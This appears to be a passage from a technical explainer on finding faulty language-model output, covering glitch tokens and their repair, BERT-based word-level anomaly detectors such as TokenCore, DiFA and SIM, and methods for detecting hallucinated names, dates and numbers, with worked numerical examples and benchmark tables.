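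An audit's results also apply only to the model tested, even if other models share its vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the same vocabulary as the 8B model but 15,878 glitch tokens instead of 22,026.

### Repairing a glitch token

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token can repair it, because the tokenizer then leaves the text in smaller pieces, but it can also break longer tokens that need the same rule. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also forms it when building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" breaks into three tokens and the model fails the tests on it. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all of Llama's glitch tokens, they repaired 36.82% of them but broke 9.73% of the normal tokens. Since there are far more normal tokens, the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

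GlitchPatch edits the tokenizer's output and leaves its rules unchanged. It replaces any known glitch token in that output with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" keeps its usual token, because GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only when it is still a separate token in the final output.

There are often many ways to split a string, and no fixed rule for choosing one works well. GlitchPatch therefore looks for the best replacement for each glitch token in advance. It ranks the possible splits with a cheap estimate, runs up to eight of them through the model, and scores each by

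U = (failures fixed / 12) − 2 × (new failures / tests passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

Suppose a model passes 6 of the 12 test prompts with the original token, and a three-token replacement fixes 5 of the other 6. The score is then 5/12 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.41. If the replacement also makes the model fail one prompt it used to pass, the score falls to about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The highest-scoring replacement has to pass another set of prompts before it enters the table of replacements.

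On average, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models (range 80.50% to 91.04%). The best earlier method, which adds small trained components to the model, repaired 70.73%. Normal tokens cannot get worse on their own, since the program never replaces them. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and other short units, cannot be repaired this way because they have no alternative spelling in normal tokens. The table also has to be rebuilt whenever the model changes, which takes up to about two hours on eight A100 processors.

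The repair helped less in tasks closer to ordinary use. Tang and colleagues had five models answer questions about names containing glitch tokens, copy whole sentences, and complete code with glitch tokens as identifiers. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8% after the repair, so about a third of the answers were still wrong.

### Reports about newer models

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the reports they cite support this only weakly. The one on Claude, a 2026 forum post titled *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a short message that announces some text, such as a story, but ends before the text appears. Claude sometimes writes the missing text instead of asking for it, as if it were still completing the user's message. It evidently understands the words but mistakes where the user's message ends, which doesn't point to a faulty vocabulary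 entry. Austin's Nerdy Things reports in *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026) that users who saw similar behaviour after a row of dashes suggested the same explanation.

The citation for GPT-6 is a bug report whose title describes an "infinite token repetition loop". Glitch tokens can cause loops, as Land and Bartolo saw in OpenAI models older than GPT-4o. But loops have other causes, and the title doesn't identify a token that the model fails to handle.

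Asking a model to repeat a suspected token is an easy way to check it. Outsiders have difficulty knowing which tokens to try in a closed model, because its embeddings, hidden states and gradients are not public. For older closed models, Land and Bartolo tried tokens that had failed in open models with the same vocabulary.

### From the vocabulary to a single response

Once an audit has produced a list of glitch tokens, a program can check every prompt for them with very little computation. Checking prompts works better than checking responses, because a model that cannot repeat a token will seldom write it.

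A match with a list of faulty tokens is only a weak sign that the response is wrong. Li and colleagues found that more than 2% of the tokens in three datasets for training chatbots were on their lists. At that rate, if the tokens were spread at random, about 98% of 200-token prompts would contain at least one. Tang and colleagues found faulty tokens in only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, and even there the tokens seldom affected whether the answer was right. GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases, after which five wrong answers became right, two right answers became wrong, and the other 482 results stayed the same.

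To check whether a glitch token caused a bad response, a provider can rerun the prompt with that token's text split into other tokens. If the model then describes an icon library instead of a fort-building game, the token was probably the cause. One changed answer does not prove this, because any small change to the input can alter a borderline response, so it helps to try several splits. Someone without access to the tokenizer can get a similar effect by adding a space or a hyphen, although this also changes the text.

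A prompt that contains no listed faulty token can still lead to a wrong output. The audits test tokens one at a time, and two tokens that work normally on their own may fail together. When Tang and colleagues stopped their program from considering pairs of neighbouring tokens, its repair rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.50% to 81.73%. Most wrong answers are also unrelated to the vocabulary. For example, a model can repeat "Tuesday", spell it and count its letters correctly, but still write it in a reply about a parcel due on Thursday.

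## How is a normal word in the wrong context found?

In "Your parcel left the Thursday this morning", every word is common, and "Thursday" is wrong only because of the words around it. Surprisal can detect this kind of contextual anomaly, but it is also high for rare words that fit, so some researchers use a model's hidden states instead.

These vectors usually come from BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, not to write text. Its base version computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token at each of 12 layers. These vectors are *contextual embeddings*, which depend on the whole sentence, so "left" has different vectors in "the parcel left the depot" and "the second door on the left". Because BERT also reads the words that follow, a detector can't score a word properly until the sentence is complete.

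The detectors learn only from normal text, so nobody has to collect examples of every possible mistake. However, they may also flag anything new, such as a reply about a product the shop has just started to sell.

### Distance to the nearest normal word

TokenCore, the detector by Cao and colleagues, stores the vectors of normal words and measures how close a new word comes to any of them. It first runs BERT on a collection of normal documents. Where BERT splits a word into several tokens, TokenCore merges their vectors by taking the highest value in each dimension. The results form a *memory bank*, M. The score of a new word with vector e is its distance to the nearest vector in the bank:

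s(e) = min ‖e − m‖, over all m in M

Suppose the vectors had only two dimensions and the bank held four words, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (5, 5) and (6, 5). A new word at (1, 3) is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so it scores 1. A word at (3, 3) falls in the gap between the two groups and scores 2.24. A detector that measured the distance to the bank's average, (3.25, 3.25), would reverse the ranking, giving the first word 2.26 and the second 0.35.

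If the score depends only on the nearest neighbour, later copies of a single mistake in the normal text will get low scores when they appear in similar sentences. The search can also be slow. A bank built from 10,000 replies of 200 words holds 2 million vectors, so checking another 200-word reply exactly takes 400 million distance calculations. Approximate searches are much faster but sometimes miss the nearest neighbour.

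TokenCore would also miss factual errors such as the wrong weekday in the parcel reply, which need other methods.

Cao and colleagues tested TokenCore on three datasets of human-written text, using half of the normal documents in each to build the bank.

| Dataset | Documents | Anomalous | Words labelled as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 4,518 | 393 | Gibberish such as "jasdhnjsdb", which the researchers inserted |
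| Restaurant reviews | 1,100 | 50 | Words that express strong criticism |
| Grammar | 300 | 30 | Grammatical errors |

They compared it with six older methods, including *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). ECOD estimates how far out in the tail a value lies in each dimension of the data separately, then combines these tail probabilities into one score. The table gives the AUROC for individual words.

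| | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 0.679 | 0.827 | 0.637 |
| ECOD | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.446 |

TokenCore was the best of the seven methods on reviews and grammar, but ECOD was clearly better at finding gibberish.

### Do the vectors hide spelling and grammar?

Cao and colleagues' explanation is that BERT's training favours meaning over form, so its vectors smooth out misspellings and grammatical errors. This is plausible for grammar. In "a social issues", the last word has the wrong ending but almost the right meaning, so its vector should be close to that of "issue". Similarly, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *SIM* that BERT's vectors for "am" and "is" are much more alike than those for "good" and "stupid".

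The evidence on misspellings suggests the opposite. Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed one letter in each of 68,725 words and compared the vectors before and after. They estimate that, even with 100 words of context, the change removed 40 to 60% of a word's "semantic identity", mainly because a misspelt word splits into different tokens. BERT splits "contenders" into "contender" and "s", but "contelders" into "con", "tel" and "ders". *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that changing one character disturbs the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as leaving out a word.

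The results on gibberish are also hard to explain by smoothing, because ECOD used the same BERT vectors as TokenCore. The vectors must contain information about the gibberish that the nearest-neighbour distance does not use well. The merging step may be part of the reason. Gibberish splits into many tokens, and the maximum of many vectors tends to be high in every dimension, the sort of pattern ECOD picks up. If so, counting the tokens in each word might work nearly as well, but Cao and colleagues did not try this.

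A distance can even rank anomalies as more normal than normal cases. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, shows how this happens when a detector measures distance from the centre of the normal data. The average squared distance of a group is

(distance of the group's centre)² + (spread of the group around its own centre)

If normal cases have a centre term of 0 and a spread term of 10, their average distance is 10. Anomalies with a centre term of 4 and a spread term of 3 have an average distance of only 7, although their centre is farther away. In Saghir's test on human-written hate speech, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, below chance, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. Saghir scored whole texts, but the arithmetic is the same for single words.

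The choice of layer matters too. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, fitted a normal distribution to the vectors from 1,000 ordinary sentences and used it to score pairs of sentences that differed in one word. With vectors from BERT's ninth layer, the sentence with a subject-verb error, such as "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", had the higher score in 95% of pairs. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer, possibly because that layer is specialised for predicting hidden words. Picking the worse of two nearly identical sentences is easier than finding an error in ordinary text, but the result shows that BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about grammar.

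### DiFA: separate scores for form and meaning

Qian and colleagues accept the smoothing explanation, so their detector, DiFA, gives each word one score for form and another for meaning.

The *form score* starts from 16 numbers. Ten describe the word's characters, including its length, its shares of digits and capitals, and how often characters repeat. The other six compare the word's BERT vector with those of the two words on either side. DiFA then measures how unusual this combination is with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

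d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x holds the word's 16 numbers, μ holds their averages over normal words, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose word length and the number of different letters have a correlation of 0.8. A word that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. A word that is equally long but two standard deviations below average in its number of different letters, such as "hmmmmmmmm", has a distance of 6.3. It scores higher because long words normally contain many different letters.

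The *meaning score* comes from three small networks. An encoder compresses the BERT vectors of a text, and a "teacher" decoder tries to rebuild them. Qian and colleagues train this pair on normal text, so it should rebuild unusual words less accurately. However, a capable teacher can learn to rebuild some unusual words too. They therefore train a simpler "student" decoder to copy the teacher's output on normal text. On an unusual word, the student has had no practice at copying the teacher, so the two are more likely to disagree. The meaning score adds the two errors:

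meaning score = D(teacher's output, original vector) + D(student's output, teacher's output)

D combines the squared distance between two vectors with a term for their difference in direction. If the teacher rebuilds an odd word with an error of only 0.3 but the student's output differs from the teacher's by 0.9, the word scores 1.2.

The two scores have different scales, so DiFA converts each into a tail probability. If N of the R normal training words score at least as high as the new word, then

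p = (1 + N) / (1 + R), and the evidence is −log p

If 99 of 9,999 normal training words score at least as high as the word being tested, p is 0.01 and the evidence is 4.6. With this many training words, the evidence cannot exceed 9.2, so every word that scores above all of them gets 9.2.

DiFA finally combines the evidence from form, F, and from meaning, S:

fused score = αS + (1 − α)F + β√(SF)

A small network chooses α and β, both between 0 and 1, separately for each word. The last term increases the score of a word that looks suspicious in both ways. For a garbled word with F = 8 and S = 2, setting α to 0.2 and β to 0.5 gives 8.8, while raising α to 0.8 reduces the score to 5.2. The network has to learn to choose α without real anomalies, so Qian and colleagues make artificial ones by scrambling the letters of normal words, replacing their vectors, or both.

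### What each score finds

Qian and colleagues also tested the form and meaning scores separately. The table shows the AUROC for individual words, with the AUPRC in brackets.

| | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 0.950 (0.130) | 0.789 (0.388) | 0.944 (0.251) |
| Meaning only | 0.986 (0.260) | 0.908 (0.248) | 0.575 (0.034) |
| Fused | 0.992 (0.458) | 0.891 (0.468) | 0.874 (0.116) |

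On the grammar dataset, the form score works well, but the meaning score has an AUPRC of about 0.03, no better than a random ranking. On reviews, the meaning score has the higher AUROC. A detector that used only one score could therefore miss most of the anomalies that the other finds.

The fused score has a lower AUROC than the better single score on both datasets. On grammar, fusion also cuts the AUPRC from 0.251 to 0.116. A likely reason is that the meaning score is mostly noise there. Some correct words get high meaning scores by chance, and they move up the ranking whenever the network gives those scores much weight. The artificial anomalies may not have prepared the network for this, because a scrambled word looks quite different from a correctly spelt word with the wrong ending.

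The AUPRC result on reviews is the opposite, with fusion scoring 0.468, compared with 0.388 for form and 0.248 for meaning. AUROC and AUPRC can rank detectors differently because AUPRC depends mostly on the words ranked most anomalous. For example, with ten anomalies among 1,000 normal words, a detector that ranks four anomalies first and scatters the other six at random has an AUROC of 0.70 and an AUPRC of about 0.41. A detector that ranks all ten just below 90 normal words has an AUROC of 0.91 but an AUPRC of only 0.06. Someone who can check only a few alarms would prefer the first detector and, for the same reason, the fused score on reviews.

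Fusion is also the safer choice when the type of anomaly is unknown. Its lowest AUROC across the three datasets is 0.874, compared with 0.789 for the form score and 0.575 for the meaning score. A detector can instead give each score its own threshold and raise an alarm when either is exceeded. It then catches every grammatical error that the form score would catch alone at the same threshold, but if each threshold flags 1% of normal words, the two together can flag up to 2%.

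The form score's success on grammar more likely comes from the six features that compare neighbouring BERT vectors than from spelling, because words like "issues" are spelled normally. If so, the vectors do carry information about grammar. This remains a guess, because the ablation does not separate these six features from the other ten.

The form score's high AUPRC on reviews is also odd, since "bad" looks as normal as "good". Cao and colleagues labelled positive reviews as normal only if they had no grammatical errors, but did not require this of complaints. The form score may therefore have detected some careless writing as well as criticism. For example, DiFA flagged "Tastless", which is both a complaint and a misspelling.

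### SIM: splitting the vector

Yan and colleagues developed a detector called SIM to address a different weakness of TokenCore. A fault may change only a few of a vector's 768 dimensions, and ordinary variation in the others can hide it. For example, suppose a normal word differs from its nearest neighbour by 1 in every dimension, so the distance is √768 ≈ 27.7. If a fault adds 16 to the squared difference in each of eight dimensions, the distance rises to only 29.9. But if we cut the vector into 16 parts of 48 dimensions and all eight affected dimensions are in one part, the distance within that part rises from 6.9 to 13.3.

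SIM cuts the vector into equal parts and combines information from all of them with an attention mechanism, which can give some parts more weight than others. Another small network then produces the score. The cuts follow the order of the dimensions, which has no particular meaning in BERT, so a fault could easily span several parts.

SIM also needs anomalies to train on, and makes them from normal vectors in three steps:

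1. It takes the vector of a normal word and finds its nearest neighbours in the current batch.
2. It moves the vector away from those neighbours, by an amount proportional to their average distance.
3. It rescales the result so that it is as far from the centre of the batch as the original was.

In two dimensions, let the centre be (0, 0), the word (3, 0) and its neighbours (2, 0) and (3, −1). Moving the word 1 unit in the direction away from both neighbours gives (3.71, 0.71), and rescaling gives (2.95, 0.56). The new point is close to the old one and just as far from the centre, so SIM cannot learn to recognise it by that distance. Training pushes the scores of normal words towards 0 and those of the artificial anomalies above a fixed margin.

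Yan and colleagues reran the older methods and added GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI language model. The table shows the AUROC for individual words, with the AUPRC in brackets.

| | Text messages | Reviews | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenCore | 0.703 (0.014) | 0.819 (0.048) | 0.640 (0.038) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.922 (0.388) | 0.475 (0.074) | 0.424 (0.028) |
| SIM | 0.984 (0.287) | 0.748 (0.178) | 0.721 (0.052) |

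SIM is much better than TokenCore at finding gibberish. On reviews, it has a lower AUROC but a higher AUPRC, so it ranks some of the critical words very high but many others too low. DiFA's published results are better than SIM's on all three datasets by both measures, although they come from separate experiments. GPT-4.1-nano is a weak model by current standards, so its results are a poor guide to how well a recent language model would do.

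The artificial anomalies were essential to SIM. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with random noise, its AUROC fell to 0.494 on text messages, 0.432 on reviews and 0.487 on grammar, all slightly below chance.

### Limits of the three datasets

All three detectors use the same small datasets, and the grammar results depend on just 30 faulty sentences. A few differently placed words could change the figures noticeably. The detectors also all use the "uncased" version of BERT, which converts text to lower case before processing it, so its vectors are identical for "US" and "us" in the same sentence.

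None of the datasets focuses on words whose meaning clashes with the rest of the sentence, like "Thursday" in the parcel example. The text messages contain gibberish, and the grammar set contains errors of form. In the reviews, "anomalous" means negative, so "tasteless" counts as an anomaly even when it fits the sentence. A detector can therefore do well on the reviews by separating criticism from praise, without being able to detect a word that does not fit.

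Li, Zhu and colleagues tested for clashes of meaning, using sentences from psychology experiments. One set had 90 pairs of sentences, such as a pair in which a plane either "landed" or "laughed" on the runway. Scores computed from BERT's vectors picked out the odd sentence in 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scores from RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more data, did so in 91%. The researchers also hid the word that differed and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two candidates. This method was right in 100% of pairs with BERT and 98% with RoBERTa.

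The gap was similar for sentences that are merely implausible, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime". BERT's vectors were right in 47% of those pairs and its probabilities in 92%. The comparison favours the probabilities, because that method was given the word to examine, while the vector method added up scores over the whole sentence. Even so, the gap is a good reason to try a model's probabilities first when looking for words with the wrong meaning.

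### Tests on model output

The published tests of TokenCore, DiFA and SIM all use human-written text, so their accuracy on chatbot replies is unknown. Related methods have had some success on model output, mostly in judging whole answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses anomaly detection to find wrong answers to reasoning problems. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance and perplexity together helped a safety monitor catch 7 percentage points more of the misaligned outputs.

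In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) came closer to scoring single words. They computed a Mahalanobis distance for every token that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B generated, then averaged the distances over each answer. The average identified bad answers better than a single distance for the whole answer, which usually did about as well as guessing. Vectors from the middle layers generally worked best.

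The method worked much better when the reference contained only tokens from good answers than when it contained tokens from all answers. A shop that built a memory bank from its chatbot's old replies would probably have to remove the bad ones first. But Vazhentsev and colleagues checked only whether answers or claims were right, so their results do not show whether the highest-scoring token was the mistake.

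The closest test on individual words comes from machine translation. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used translations by the language model Aya23-35B in which people had marked about 5% of the text as errors. They measured average precision, which is nearly the same as AUPRC. Random guessing scored 0.05, the model's surprisal 0.08 and its entropy 0.10. The best detector trained on human-marked errors reached only 0.16. They also tested BLOOD, an anomaly detector based on how smoothly a model's vectors change between layers, on two other translation models, where it did no better than chance. They did not test a memory bank or Mahalanobis distance.

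Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. For one of those two models, Sarti and colleagues had corrections from six professional editors per language and checked how well each editor's changes predicted those of the other five. The editors' average precision was 0.28, compared with 0.23 for surprisal, 0.33 for the best trained detector and 0.17 for random guessing.

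## How are false names, dates and numbers found in fluent text?

Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer, "Martha Lindqvist opened our first shop in 1987," when the true year is 1991. The sentence is good English and none of its words clash. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a *hallucination*. Like the wrong weekday in the parcel reply, the wrong year is a contextual anomaly, so a detector needs something to compare it with.

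A detector can check a year in a text about a company using the probabilities the model computed as it wrote the year, the model's answers when asked again, or a document such as the company's own history page. These checks can disagree. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that a statement can be true and still have no support in the text the model was supposed to use.

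### Probability and entropy

When a model has not learned a fact, it often spreads its probability over several candidates, such as four different years, which raises entropy. A simple detector therefore flags names, dates and numbers with high entropy or surprisal.

Entropy is also high where there are many ways to say the same thing. After "Martha Lindqvist", for example, the model might give "opened", "founded" and "started" similar probabilities. One remedy, Claim-Conditioned Probability, uses a second model to check whether each alternative would change the meaning. Having "1985" as an alternative to "1987" raises the score because it changes the meaning, while having "founded" as an alternative to "opened" does not.

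Agnimo and colleagues tested this method and 45 other measures of uncertainty on three older models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). Most measures worked moderately well or better on short factual questions, but many were close to chance at finding replies that strayed from a supplied text. The best measures often differed from task to task. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a reply's vectors are, was among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. A likely reason is that the same model writes both the true and the false replies, so the false ones need not look unusual.

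### Asking again and comparing the answers

If the model is guessing, it may guess differently next time. *Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues made widely known with a paper in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Suppose we ask ten times when the first shop opened:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | "1987", "In 1987", "It opened in 1987" and so on | 6 |
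| 1991 | "1991", "The year was 1991" and so on | 3 |
| 1978 | "In 1978" | 1 |

In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group stands in for the probability of that meaning:

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

If all ten answers meant 1987, the result would be 0 bits. Without the grouping, ten different wordings of "1987" would count as ten different answers and give 3.32 bits, the highest possible value.

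A second model usually forms the groups by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. "In spring 1987" implies "in 1987" but not the reverse, so a strict check would put them in different groups. The method also requires generating about ten times as much text, and it gives one score per question rather than one per token. Using it on a long reply requires turning each doubtful detail into a question or matching the details across several replies.

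Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, proposed a shortcut that scores tokens directly. It generates three replies and measures how much the log-probability varies at each position t:

Var(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ (log pᵢ(t) − μ(t))²

Here n is the number of replies and μ(t) is the average log-probability at that position. If the three tokens there have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 1.07, above the threshold of 0.5. But if all three have a probability of 0.1, the variance is 0, although the model's uncertainty was high each time. When the replies are worded differently, their tokens also stop lining up, so the method may compare a year in one reply with a verb in another.

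Kumar tested three small models, GPT-Neo 125M, Falcon 1B and Mistral 7B, which were already old when the study appeared in July 2025. On 100 unanswerable questions, the method flagged 72% of GPT-Neo's tokens and 27% of Mistral's. The study did not compare the flags with token labels, so these percentages don't show how often the method was right.

### Errors the model repeats

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If it has wrongly learned that the shop opened in 1987, it may give that year a probability of 0.97 every time. The entropy is then low, ten samples agree and the variance is near 0, just as with a fact it has learned correctly.

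In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse detectors do on errors that a model repeats. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since an error that never varies has a semantic entropy of about 0. But token probability also did worse, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86 on other errors and 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones.

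The problem may grow as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors.

Some repeated errors disappear when the user lets the model say it doesn't know. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) asked two models the same questions in many wordings. When the instructions allowed only an answer, the models never gave the right answer or expressed doubt in 36% of the cases they had got wrong. This fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited them to write "I don't know", because they then expressed doubt at least once in most of these cases. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the persistent errors that remained. The detectors gave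 their highest scores to cases where the model had expressed doubt, which a reader can often see without a detector.

A confident error can also come from a misleading cue in the question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes a musician who is linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to the act All-Stars. The correct answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record company.

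Tong and colleagues' detector removes the keyword that most affects the model's preference between the two answers. If the original answer was wrong, the preference often moves to the right one, whereas if it was right, the model more often ends up with no clear preference. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where the model knew the relevant facts. It could not help with the shop's opening date if the model had learned the wrong year, and Tong and colleagues recommend outside evidence for such cases.

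### Probes that flag invented details

One way to use outside evidence is to check many statements in advance and train a probe on the results. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this for entities, such as names, dates and citations, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). Their probe scores each token as the model writes it and adds almost no computation.

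To get labels, the researchers had several models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of them. In another check, Claude found 80.6% of 904 planted errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

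The simpler version is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's hidden state in a layer near the end of the model, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. A label covers a whole phrase, but the fault may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only "02" is wrong. Training therefore begins by judging every token and gradually shifts to judging only the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

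The other version, a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own layers. These additions make the probe more accurate but can change what the model writes, so the researchers recommend penalising such changes during training.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first two rows, each case is an entity, which takes the score of its highest-scoring token. Each case is an answer for trivia and a whole solution for mathematics.

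| | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers did not train the probes on the medical or mathematics test sets. The mathematics result suggests that the probes learned something more general than how to recognise invented names, because the mathematics solutions contain no separate entities to check. The probes also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on their own model's text. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

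Even the best probe raises many false alarms. With a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers. In a reply with 27 correct entities and 3 invented ones, it would catch about two of the invented ones and wrongly flag about three of the correct ones. In a test where the model stopped and declined to answer whenever a token scored too high, about half of the correct answers were lost when errors fell by a worthwhile amount. The probes can also miss errors that involve only real entities, such as a reply that credits a real employee with opening a shop that a colleague opened.

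Tan and colleagues' experiment shows how well probes deal with repeated errors. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

| | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The probe is far better than semantic entropy at detecting self-consistent errors, but it still does worse on them than on other errors. For the last row, Tan and colleagues also fed each answer to Qwen2.5-14B, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and took a weighted average of the two scores. Adding a second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. A second model would help less with a misconception common in both models' training data.

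*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) suggests that better detection does not depend mainly on more elaborate probes. In a controlled test with paired examples, plain logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952. Nearly all of the signal lay in a single direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance.

Scores are lower when a probe has to mark every token of a false passage. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested this on text written by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. For tokens after the first in a false passage, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.74 and the AUPRC was about 0.45, compared with a chance AUPRC of 0.27. They also found that another model, even a smaller one, can find the start of a false passage as well as or better than the model that wrote the text.

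### Checking the text against a source

A checker can also find false details by comparing the text with a document. It takes each statement in the text, looks for the relevant passage in the document and decides whether that passage supports the statement. If the company's history page gives 1991, the checker can flag "1987" even if the model assigned that date a high probability.

Detectors locate the unsupported words in several ways. Some learn from replies in which people have marked such words. Others give the reply and the source to a language model and ask it to list the unsupported passages. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a method that hides a phrase in the reply and tries to recover it from the source. Low confidence suggests that the phrase is unsupported, and the best match shows a reader where in the source to check.

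*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal vectors for each token with and without the source. If removing the source hardly changes them, the token probably did not come from it. The exception, which the method allows for, is when the information arrived through an earlier token. For instance, once the model has copied "Martha" from the history page, it may produce "Lindqvist" without using the page again.

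It also smooths the scores of neighbouring tokens, because false passages usually span several words. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counted 13,277 such passages in RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which people marked the words that the source did not support. The median length was five words, and only 10.5% were a single word.

The broadest recent comparison is *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), which combines 6,461 examples from existing datasets and covers six tasks, including summaries, translations and answers to questions. It reports the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The table shows how well three detectors marked the exact unsupported words.

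| | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.498 |

The trained detectors do well on text like their training data and poorly on other summaries. The prompted model performs more evenly across tasks, and letting it reason before answering raised its average score from 0.425 to 0.498. GPT-5-mini is a small model that others have since surpassed, so a current model may do better.

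The F1 scores also make the detectors look worse than they are, because people disagree about where an error starts and ends. GPT-5-mini at least partly marked 75% of the passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. No person checked that figure, so it is only a rough estimate.

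Comparison with a source can also give the wrong result when the source is wrong or incomplete. If the history page contains the wrong year, a reply that repeats it passes the check. A correct fact fails if the page leaves it out. If nobody supplies a source, the checker has to find one. In *SHAM-Bench*, GPT-5-mini scored 0.603 on questions that came with a passage and 0.402 on open questions, for which the researchers had to retrieve one. Searching is also slow. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain dozens of claims, each of which may need several searches.

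### How labels and length inflate the scores

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies have decided this with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers commonly label an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

If the reference answer is "Thursday" and the model writes "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday", only one of the model's six words matches, so the score is 0.29 and the rule labels a correct answer as wrong. If the reference is "Thursday 5 March" and the model writes "Tuesday 5 March", the score is 0.67 and the rule accepts the wrong day.

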